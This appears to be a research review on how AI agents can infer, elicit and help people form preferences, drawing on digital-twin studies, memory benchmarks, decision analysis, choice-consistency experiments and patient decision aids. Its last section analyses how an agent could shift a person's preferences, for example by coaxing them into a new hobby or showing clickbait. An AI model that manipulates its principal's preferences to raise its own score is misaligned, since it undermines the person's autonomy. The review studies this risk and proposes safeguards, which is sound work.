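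The results from the games matter more for an agent that spends money. Knowing a person's life story didn't help Claude predict their choices, although people's own choices were more repeatable than its predictions. The specially trained model had a lower error because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Risk research has found a similarly weak link between how people describe themselves and what they do in tasks with real money.

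An agent may learn almost as much from an interview much shorter than two hours. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a large German household survey that was not designed for this purpose. They used three models with downloadable weights, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, to predict the participants' answers to 183 withheld questions. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers reached 0.59, so if a twin's answer was above the median, the person's answer had about a 70% chance of being above it too. The twins were more accurate when the prompt contained the person's past answers in full instead of a summary, which is a reason for an agent to keep the original record of someone's choices and not just a profile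 based on it.

### Questions unlike the ones the model has seen

The withheld questions in the German study came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt. A model given details of someone's job and family can infer a lot about their working hours or household without learning any general tradeoff the person makes.

The most thorough test of new material started with *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 US adults. On 17 withheld tasks, its twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people's own retests. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. They compared people and twins on 164 outcomes, measuring accuracy as:

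accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| ÷ range of possible answers

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of extra answers were no more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts, though they were somewhat better at ranking people from low to high. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results overall, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23. Noise in single answers limits how high the correlation can go. But even if these answers were as unreliable as the behavioral tasks in risk research, which have a reliability of 0.25, correcting for noise would only raise the correlation from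 0.20 to about 0.39.

An agent can also make an expensive mistake by relying on a twin with an accuracy of 0.75. Suppose a question asks what an hour is worth, from $0 to $100, and a person answers $20 while their twin answers $45. The twin scores 0.75, but an agent relying on it would pay $30 to skip an hour-long queue against the person's wishes.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins can reproduce an experiment's overall result without capturing which people drive it. They reanalyzed the twins' answers, generated by GPT-4.1-mini, in 12 experiments from the original dataset. In a framing experiment, the change of wording moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median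 correlation across the experiments was 0.028. So a twin might correctly suggest that people in general respond to framing but be almost no help in finding out whether a particular principal does.

Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain their much better survey results, but their questions were also more closely related to the information the model had about each person. People naturally mention their views on religion and politics in a two-hour interview about their lives, but not how they would react to a new hiring algorithm. The economic games support this second explanation, since giving the newer model more information about each person didn't improve its predictions there. Nobody has yet run the newest models on Peng and colleagues' 19 studies in a way that would separate the two causes.

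*MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly, using years of real Amazon reviews to predict how people would rate products in one category from their reviews in others. GPT-5's predicted ratings for home and kitchen products were off by 0.43 stars on average when it had none of the person's reviews, and by 0.30 when it had their electronics reviews. Book reviews helped much less, perhaps because brand and durability matter for both blenders and headphones but not for novels.

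Even the electronics result may reflect rating habits more than tastes. Someone who gives nearly everything five stars will do so in every category, and a model can learn this without learning what the person wants from a blender. When GPT-5 ranked products by how much they would interest the person, it scored 0.61 out of 1 using past reviews from the same category and 0.30 using reviews from three other categories. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have included different people. The models tested, which also included Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025.

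Better methods can improve transfer. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents a training method that cut the loss of performance in unfamiliar domains by 47.9%, leaving a loss of about 6 points. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model's accuracy rose from 46% to 82.5% when it was given preferences from other domains that shared a personality trait with the question, and fell when it was given unrelated preferences. But those preferences were already labeled by trait. An agent would have to infer whether a person who likes hostels and a cheap phone plan chooses both out of thrift, or chooses hostels to meet people.

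### Preferences applied where they don't belong

An assistant that remembers preferences can also apply them where they don't fit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stored preference can silently set the default options when an agent uses a tool. An agent that has noted "prefers nonstop flights" might filter out every connecting flight, even when the person is on a tight budget and would gladly accept a layover.

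Several benchmarks test whether an assistant uses what it remembers about a person only where it applies. According to *OP-Bench* (2026), an assistant can score well on memory and still bring up personal details where they don't help. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models decide whether a preference should dominate an answer, support it or play no part. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes preferences that belong to a different person or audience, and preferences that the user has since replaced.

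Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, ran the clearest test of scope, with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Each of their 1,227 pairs keeps a preference and a request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. Models first chose among four replies, then wrote their own. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
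|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Models were much better at recognizing a suitable reply than at writing one. Seeing the alternatives may act as a cue that the preference can be set aside. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of writing suitable replies from 17.9% to 26.8%, so an agent might do better still if, before acting, it had to list at least one option that ignores the stored preference.

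The scoring of written answers is harsh in some respects. An AI judge counted even implicit reliance on the preference against an answer, and Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, although such answers may be sensible when an assistant isn't sure. But even if every excluded pair for Claude Opus 5 counted as a success, its success rate would rise only to about 21%.

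Whether each preference should give way is harder to settle. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, and two people who checked a sample of the pairs agreed almost perfectly on when the preferences should apply. Yet a coffee enthusiast might rather wait. The benchmark doesn't include a tradeoff weight for how much convenience this user would give up for better coffee, so it can show that a model ignores the situation but not what the user would have chosen.

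Preferences about being interrupted seem especially hard to carry over. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), one form of memory improved an agent's choice of how to interact with its user by 9.6 percentage points, but only to 59.2%. The other memory systems saved users' objections but failed to retrieve them before the agent acted. Preferences from one context were also misapplied in others. Someone who told an agent not to ask about small purchases may still want it to ask before it replies to their sister.

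### Weights the person would endorse

A model can predict a person's choices well without finding the right weights. Suppose that whenever a person books a flight, they can pay $60 more to save 3 hours, and they always choose the cheaper flight. A model that values their time at $5 an hour and one that values it at $18 will both predict every booking. Their predictions differ only when saving an hour costs between $5 and $18. To find the weight the person gives to time, the agent needs to see choices at different prices, especially near the point where the person would switch.

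Market researchers collect such choices with conjoint analysis, in which people choose among products whose features and prices vary systematically, and a statistical model estimates the weight on each feature. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) instead has digital twins built from customers' reviews make these choices. The resulting weights describe the twin, and researchers can check whether they also describe the customer only by giving the customer the same task. One reason to check is 2023 work by Brand and colleagues, cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, which found that an unmodified GPT model's estimates of what people would pay were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign. After the model was trained on real choices about the same kind of product, its estimates had the right sign and roughly the right size.

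If the customer's choices do match, the weights would describe what the customer does, including any regular mistakes, because behavior alone can't separate values from errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. To learn whether the customer endorses the weights, someone has to show the customer the weights or their implications.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes an experiment on broad values in which an AI system answered dilemmas in the voice of each of 20 people, who then rated the answers without knowing how it had produced each one. Some answers drew on the person's past chats with the AI and some on their scores on Schwartz's values survey. Others reversed the person's values or were random. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports that on personal questions, the chat-based answers averaged 4.83 on a six-point scale of how much they sounded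 like the person, and the reversed ones averaged 2.27. On questions about wealth and responsibility, the survey-based answers scored slightly higher than the chat-based ones, although the survey gave the AI only 19 numbers per person.

Participants then compared a chart of their values from the survey with one the AI had inferred, and 5 of the 20 preferred the AI's. One of them realized that she had misread survey questions that the AI had interpreted correctly, which is a good reason to change her mind. But the researchers also found that the process changed how participants saw themselves. Someone who accepts a chart after reading the AI's explanation for every score may be recognizing their own values or adopting a persuasive description of them.

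An agent also needs to get the person's reasons right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses an experiment to separate decisions from reasons. Its 121 participants filled in a values questionnaire and received AI advice on dilemmas. The advice combined each of two decisions with each of two reasons, so a person could get a recommendation that fits their values with a justification that doesn't. The difference matters when an agent acts for someone over a long time. If the agent thinks someone stays near an ailing parent because the rent is low, it will make the right decision this year but suggest moving when the rent goes up.

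For tradeoff weights, checking that people reject reversed values is too easy a test. Almost anyone who cares about their family can spot an answer from someone who doesn't, but few people could say whether $15 or $35 is closer to what an hour is worth to them. Researchers could show some people the weight a model had inferred and others a plausible wrong one, explain both equally well, and ask whether the number seems right, then ask again a month later in a different setting. If people accepted whichever number they were shown, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the model had inferred a weight they already held.

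## Trials of methods that help people form preferences

If someone has no settled price for an hour of their time, an agent can't discover one, but it may be able to help them work one out. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because it means helping to build a set of values instead of uncovering one that already exists. People can construct preferences badly, so the paper proposes a "building code" that describes the faults that can arise and offers guidelines for reducing them.

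Decision analysts have a procedure that guards against some of the faults seen in elicitation experiments. It takes a while, so it is better suited to choosing a job than to choosing a flight.

### A session with three job offers

Suppose a person has three job offers, one of them near an ailing parent. Before discussing the offers, the analyst asks what the person wants from a job, so that the answers don't just repeat what the employers advertised. They settle on three objectives and check that none overlap, because an objective listed twice tends to get extra weight.

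| Offer | Yearly take-home pay | Commuting per week | Days a year with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the parent | $50,000 | 10 hours | 60 |
| In the nearest city | $56,000 | 2 hours | 25 |
| Abroad | $60,000 | 4 hours | 10 |

The analyst then states the ranges, which are $50,000 to $60,000 for pay, 10 hours a week down to 2 for commuting, and 10 to 60 days a year for time with the parent. People often ignore ranges when they rate importance, so the next question includes them.

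To find the swing weights, the analyst describes an imaginary job with the worst level of everything and asks which objective the person would most like to raise to its best level. The person picks the 50 extra days with their parent, which get 100 points. By comparison, they give the shorter commute 60 points and the higher pay 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

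If value rises in a straight line across each range, the city job scores 0.3 on days with the parent, 1 on commuting and 0.6 on pay:

V(city) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57

The job near the parent gets 0.50 and the job abroad about 0.43, so the city job wins. (The analyst should also test the straight lines, for example by asking whether the first 25 extra days matter as much as the last 25.)

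The weights imply prices too. Over 50 working weeks, the range in commuting comes to 400 hours a year:

- an hour of commuting = (0.3 ÷ 400) ÷ (0.2 ÷ $10,000) = $37.50
- a day with the parent = (0.5 ÷ 50) ÷ (0.2 ÷ $10,000) = $500

The analyst then checks the weights by a second method, asking how much yearly pay the person would give up for each improvement. The person says they would give up $5,000 for 10 more days with their parent, which fits the weights. But they would give up only $4,000 to commute 6 hours a week instead of 10. That is $20 for each hour saved, while the weights implied $37.50.

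Compared with the city job, the job near the parent offers 35 more days, worth $17,500, but pays $6,000 less and takes 400 more hours of commuting. The two jobs tie if an hour is worth $28.75. The value of an hour is above that figure using the swing weights and below it using the dollar answer, so the two methods favor different jobs. Averaging the two values gives exactly $28.75, which leaves the jobs tied.

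The analyst shows the person both answers and asks what they were thinking of each time. Either answer could be inaccurate. People give money more weight when they answer in dollars, which would lower the second price, and the person may have assigned points without thinking hard about the range. Perhaps they realize they had pictured driving in winter, though most of the commute would be by train. They reduce the commute to 40 points, which values an hour at $25, and the job near the parent comes out ahead by $1,500 a year.

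If the analyst had asked more about the winter drives, the person might have stopped at 50 points. An hour would then be worth $31.25 and the city job would win. With a result this close, the analyst can help most by telling the person that these three objectives barely separate the two jobs. They could then look for something the list left out, such as whether they would enjoy the work.

### Judging a preference with no earlier answer to match

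According to Payne and colleagues, the building code for measuring preferences must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A company predicting what shoppers will buy may need to reproduce the store's hurried conditions, including their faults, when it questions them. Someone designing a plan to serve a person well has reason to remove those faults. A long-horizon agent both predicts and designs. It might predict that its principal will reject an expensive flight at first glance, but also think they would want it after comparing it with the alternatives.

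An agent's prediction of what a person will prefer can be checked against the person's later behavior, but when the agent helps someone form a preference, there is no earlier answer to check against, so it has to rely on indirect tests. Four tests seem reasonable, though a badly formed preference could pass any one of them.

| Standard | Test for the job decision | How a bad answer could pass |
|---|---|---|
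| Stability | Ask a month later what a shorter commute is worth | The person remembers the number |
| Agreement across methods | Offer a choice between two new imaginary jobs | Both methods share a bias |
| Informedness | Ask the person to describe a typical week in each job, and check the facts | They know the facts but gave one vivid worry too much weight |
| Later endorsement | A year on, explain how they reached the decision and ask whether they still accept it | They have grown used to the job |

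The test of agreement needs a question from outside the session, because the analyst has already asked the person to make the earlier answers consistent. Even a preference that passes all four tests may not be the only one the person could have formed. On the construction view, two careful sessions might lead the same person to different preferences that are both sound.

### Letting people revise contradictory answers

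The reconciliation step has had the most careful testing, mainly with choices about risk. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. The amounts were what the student could spend each year from age 65. One set of amounts produced these two plans:

- a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000
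- a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000

Students saw such plans in several formats. One showed a tree in which chance decided first how the investment did by age 50 and then how it did afterwards. Another showed only the final probabilities, as in the list. Across all the sets of amounts, 25% of students chose one particular plan when they saw the tree, and 43% chose it when they saw only the final probabilities.

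The researchers then showed students pairs of their own answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose the same plan both times or different ones. Students could choose one plan for both answers, keep both answers, or reverse both. The researchers also showed them about as many placebo pairs, in which the two answers agreed, to check whether students would change their answers just because someone asked about them.

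Two to four weeks later, 237 of these students came back and repeated the procedure with new choices. They made their answers consistent in 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and changed only 1.9% of the placebos. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible.

Some of this fall was inevitable, because the procedure kept pointing out conflicts and inviting students to remove them. Agreement between the two sessions is a better test. Students' choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before any revision and 72.2% after it. Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which gave them a reason to choose differently. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

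Revision removed nearly two-thirds of the inconsistencies but only about a fifth of the disagreement between sessions, even when the amounts stayed the same. As Benjamin and colleagues conclude, the students moved toward a common set of preferences. But an agent that helped someone make their answers completely consistent could still get noticeably different answers three weeks later.

Students attributed 45.7% of their revisions to having made a mistake the first time, and 38.4% to answering all the questions, which they said had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both reasons as support for the rule that the choices should match. The difference matters for an agent, because only the students who reported a mistake were describing a preference they already had. When students declined to rank options that they had ranked in a circle, the most common reason was that they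 didn't know what they preferred (45.6%), compared with 15.0% for the options being equally good.

Students remained inconsistent in one respect. Under expected utility theory, someone choosing between a safe and a risky investment at 50 should make the same choice whether or not they turned down a safe investment at 35. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The paper's introduction gives a neighboring rule as the exception, but the detailed results suggest it was this one. Some students may have felt that a rejected safe option still mattered.

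Revisions tended to favor riskier investments. According to the study's statistical model, this may be because the students made fewer mistakes, not because they became more willing to take risks. Suppose a student prefers the risky plan but picks the safer one by mistake 30% of the time. If careful thought cuts these mistakes to 10%, the student's risky choices rise from 70% to 90%, with no change in taste. In the model, the variance of such errors fell by roughly 70%, and average risk aversion showed no clear change. The estimates of risk aversion are noisy, though, and the model assumes that everyone's true preferences obey expected utility theory. The choices were also hypothetical, and most of the students were at least 40 years from retirement.

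People become somewhat more consistent even if nobody points out their contradictions. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants broke several rules of rational choice less often in the last round of repeated decisions than in the first. But in their last 15 decisions, 33% still broke the basic rule that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when some of the other options are removed.

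Asking people for reasons may also help. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier papers that used a problem like the epidemic one. In an experiment by Miller and Fagley, the effect of the wording disappeared when people wrote down reasons before choosing. Sieck and Yates found in three experiments that writing reasons reduced the effect but did not remove it. Giving reasons can also make some judgments worse, including those that rest on feelings, such as which painting to choose.

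### Mistakes or deliberate exceptions

An agent that finds a contradiction in a person's answers could ask which answer to change, or whether the person accepts the rule that makes them contradictory. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested both approaches, using real money, with 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. Participants first decided which of six rules they wanted used to choose between lotteries for them. They then made their own choices, and the researchers showed them any that conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

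About 85% of participants accepted each rule. Those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The researchers also offered six deliberately unappealing rules that reversed the originals, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", and only about 10% accepted these.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
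| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

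Overall, participants who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But the results differed greatly between rules. Participants also changed their choices in 20% of conflicts with a reversed rule, which suggests that some people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they have agreed to.

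The rule about mixing lotteries did especially badly in an online follow-up with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reversed version just as often. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version of the laboratory experiment in which choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. An agent that found dozens of contradictions in someone's records would do better to raise only the two or three that affect a large decision.

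In 2026, two teams questioned how far the result extends. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data and found that people reliably favored the real rule over its reversed version for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about removing an option. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about removing an option, with smaller effects. For two of the other rules, the original data contain only seven or eight conflicts with the reversed version, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a real difference.

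Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came closer to reversing the conclusion. They suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better, and that the original lotteries gave people no reason to break a rule on purpose. So they left out the absurd rules and used lotteries like these, in which the same random number determines both payoffs:

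| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The rule about better chances therefore favors the first. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret could reasonably choose the second lottery.

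The main analysis covers 237 participants and four rules. About a quarter of the cases were violations that the researchers could classify clearly. Nearly 70% of these were intentional: the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The rest were mistakes that the person corrected. For the rule that favors Lottery 1, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

This design may count too many violations as intentional. Participants had to click a button to make any changes, so someone who had declined a rule, broken it and then lost interest would count as having rejected it deliberately. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may count too few, since participants saw only conflicts with rules they had already accepted.

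These experiments suggest that asking people to reconcile a rule with a choice is another elicitation method, which itself influences the answer. Whether people give up the rule or the choice depends partly on whether the screen shows them a reason for breaking the rule. An agent that notices its principal paid $40 an hour for a cleaner but refused to pay $20 an hour for a faster flight can present the two decisions without calling them inconsistent, and ask whether the hours saved were different.

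### Decision aids for patients

Medical researchers have tested help with real decisions on a much larger scale. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out a decision, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which features matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) updates a review first published in 2003. Cochrane, which published the update, reports that it includes 209 studies with 107,698 participants.

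Jenkins, in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, reports that the reviewed studies covered 71 decisions, most often about heart disease, cancer, mental health and joint replacement. Patients who used decision aids knew more about their options, judged the risks more accurately and felt better informed. Their choices matched their values more clearly, and their consultations didn't take substantially longer.

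This is the best evidence for any method of helping people form preferences, if methods are judged by how well they inform people. The better match between choices and values is harder to interpret, because an aid can influence both. Suppose a patient with a bad knee rates pain relief 9 out of 10 and avoiding surgery 4, then chooses a knee replacement. If she had first watched a video about surgical complications, she might have rated pain relief 5 and avoiding surgery 8, then declined the operation. Either choice would match her values at the time equally well.

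The comparison also provides little evidence about exercises for clarifying values on their own. According to Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the trials compared the aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing. An aid contains both medical facts and help with values, so either part could have produced the benefit. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give two groups of patients the same facts and only one group the exercise.

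The trials provide even less evidence on whether people later endorse their choices. According to a summary in NZ Doctor, the evidence on whether patients stick with the option they chose is still inadequate, and no study measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. For the patient with the bad knee, measuring such an outcome would mean checking a year later whether she got the relief or avoided the risks she had said mattered most.

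### When a question is not enough

AI agents usually help people specify what they want by asking clarifying questions. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that this works only for people who know enough to answer. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that lug depth, the depth of the tread, affects which ground they can walk on safely, so asking what lug depth they prefer won't get a useful answer.

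Their model, CoPref, borrows a distinction that economists use for products and sorts features by what a person needs in order to form a preference:

- For a search feature, such as price or size, a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, people need to see examples, because they know what they like only when they see it.
- For a credence feature, such as a choice between the fabrics viscose and lyocell, they need an explanation.

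At each point in a conversation, the user has preferences about only some of the features. The agent adds a feature to this set by mentioning it in the right way. A question, an example or an explanation works for a search feature, but a question never works for the other two kinds.

In a test of the idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about 10 features, such as the neckline and the material, and could ask for examples or an explanation if unsure. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% had features in all three categories. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

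People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Such help usually gets people from "I don't know" to an answer, but these results don't show how good the answer is, because any written preference counted as a success. The study didn't ask again later or show different people different examples. It also had no group that got the same question twice without help, and some people might have come up with an answer the second time anyway.

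A fairly cheap study could fill these gaps. It could show half of the shoppers three loose sweaters and one fitted one, and the other half three fitted ones and one loose one. The difference in the fit the two groups asked for would measure how much the examples had shaped their preferences.

### A benchmark with a hidden target

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark that tests AI agents with simulated shoppers who follow the CoPref model. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 shoppers for each. Each shopper's target is the last item that a real person in the data bought or rated at least 4 stars out of 5. The shopper starts aware of only a few of the target's features.

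The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalog of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items and recommends five. The shopper picks one of them, using only the preferences that have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so it has to find the target and teach the shopper enough to recognize it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation with a CoPref shopper. After these conversations, none of the five models exceeded 56% in any category. GPT-5.2 reached 56% for clothes but only 6% for books.

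GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could state every preference when asked, and 27.7% with those who needed examples or explanations for some features. The need for help therefore explains only part of its failures. For clothes, its five recommendations included the target 65% of the time, but the shopper picked the target only 56% of the time.

The models asked shoppers questions and showed them examples but seldom taught them anything, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. The smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini had the best average score, 36%, partly because it continued its conversations for longer. Its score rose to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of the items it showed with complete ones from the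 catalog. Giving models the shopper's past ratings didn't help. Newer models than these five may well score higher.

CoShop tests whether an agent can help people discover features they hadn't thought about. It is a much weaker test of whether an agent can help people form preferences, because the target product is fixed before the conversation starts. If the target is a wide boot, any explanation of boot width makes the shopper want a wide one. A real shopper might choose a narrow boot after hearing about control on steep ground, or a wide one after hearing about blisters. The benchmark can't detect when an agent steers the shopper this way, and an agent that led the shopper to a different pair they would like better would score zero.

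Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users form each preference in a single step and never revise it. The sorting of features is also rough because it compares how often a feature appears in each person's past purchases with how often it appears in the whole catalog. As a result, the benchmark treats a book's author as something every reader needs explained.

A test of whether assistants help people construct preferences would need real people and no hidden set of preferences for the assistant to find. Researchers could randomly assign shoppers to assistants that presented the same facts in different orders, then compare what the shoppers wanted afterward. A month later, they could ask the shoppers about the same features in a new format and whether they still wore what they had bought. Suppose shoppers with one assistant mostly chose warm sweaters, shoppers with the other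 mostly chose light ones, and both groups were still happy with them. The researchers could conclude that both assistants had helped, but they couldn't tell which kind of sweater the shoppers had wanted all along.

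## Evidence on how far AI systems change what people want

An assistant that leaves some shoppers wanting warm sweaters and others wanting light ones has changed what people want, even if nobody intended it. This hardly matters for sweaters, but an agent that works for someone for years could affect how much they care about their career, savings or free time. The person would then judge the agent's work by standards it had helped to create.

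### Which self should judge the agent

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an agent's actions can change a person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's reward function depends on θ, so the same year of the agent's work can get one score under the person's initial θ and another under their final θ. An agent that tries to get the highest score needs a rule for which of these scores count.

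Suppose a person spends their evenings reading. Over the next two years, an agent can either leave them alone or coax them into a new hobby. They would dislike the hobby at first, but after a year they would love it and find reading dull. They score each year out of 10:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A year of reading | 5 | 1 |
| A year of the hobby | 2 | 9 |

The agent's best choice depends on the rule:

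| Rule | Leave alone | Coax | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self scores both years | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Leave alone |
| Each year's self scores that year | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | Coax |
| The self at the end scores both years | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Coax |
| No possible self may do worse than if left alone | Earlier self 10, changed self 2 | Earlier self 4, changed self 18 | Leave alone |

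The scores are the same whether the hobby is sports betting or the cello, so no rule that uses only these scores can get both cases right. Two of these rules turn a contented reader into a gambler if the hobby is betting, and the other two deny the person something they would have loved if it is the cello.

Planning further ahead can also change which option scores higher. If the person scores each year by the preferences they have that year, leaving them alone wins over one year, 5 to 2, but coaxing them wins over ten years, 83 to 50. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the change is permanent, changing the person always scores higher over a long enough plan if the changed person would give higher scores on average. But a system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

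Letting the earlier self decide can lock a person into their old preferences. If they already gamble when the agent starts work, the agent would keep them gambling even after they wanted to stop. This approach can also lead to changes they come to hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

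Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too restrictive. Their invented examples show that the rules can fail, but not how often they would. The strictest rule, which protects every possible version of the person, often permits only inaction. Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant, because even changing the subject when someone asks whether to take up the cello may influence them.

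### Five conditions on how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose governing how a person's preferences change over time. Their agent still tries to improve the person's well-being, but it may use only plans that meet five conditions throughout. They divide preferences into layers (passing wants, practical goals, identity and values) and track beliefs separately. They also distinguish the agent's actions from how a product presents its options, which designers control.

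| Condition | What it requires of the agent | How far researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers below a limit | Only after deciding how to score a clash between, say, a craving and a commitment |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's regret at the end below a limit | By asking, although the changed person gives the answer |
| Bounded influence (protection from manipulation) | Keep preferences close to where they would have gone under a comparison policy | Fairly well for groups, poorly for one person |
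| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that affect preferences | Well, where the facts are known |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | Partly: control over outcomes is easier to measure than freedom to change one's mind |

Kanwal and Tran don't specify which measures to use or where to set the limits. Epistemic integrity seems the easiest to test. If an agent keeps predicting hour-long waits for queues that take 20 minutes, the person it serves will pay too much to avoid them, and the error can be found by comparing the agent's recorded forecasts with the actual waits.

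Reflective endorsement is easy to ask about but hard to interpret, because both the gambler and the cellist might say they were glad they changed. Much therefore depends on the limit on influence, which Kanwal and Tran apply to a running total:

total influence = sum, over all periods, of the distance between the person's preferences with the agent and under the comparison policy

Suppose a person would have kept valuing an hour at $20, but one conversation leads them to value it at $25 from then on. The formula counts this $5 gap every month, so the total reaches $60 after a year. If the change wore off after a month, the total would be $5. The formula therefore penalizes lasting changes most, including those the person wanted. Kanwal and Tran also set a limit for each period, which they describe as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far preferences can be from what they would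 otherwise have been.

Researchers could estimate an agent's average effect on what people want by randomly giving some people the agent and others an alternative. They could not measure its effect on a particular person, because nobody can observe how that person's year would have gone without it. The average could also mislead, because an agent that made half its users thriftier and the other half freer with money might leave it unchanged.

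The comparison policy can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, for example. They also accept that inaction is the wrong standard when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. This makes the framework more flexible, but whoever picks the comparison also decides much of what counts as too much influence.

### What persuasion experiments found

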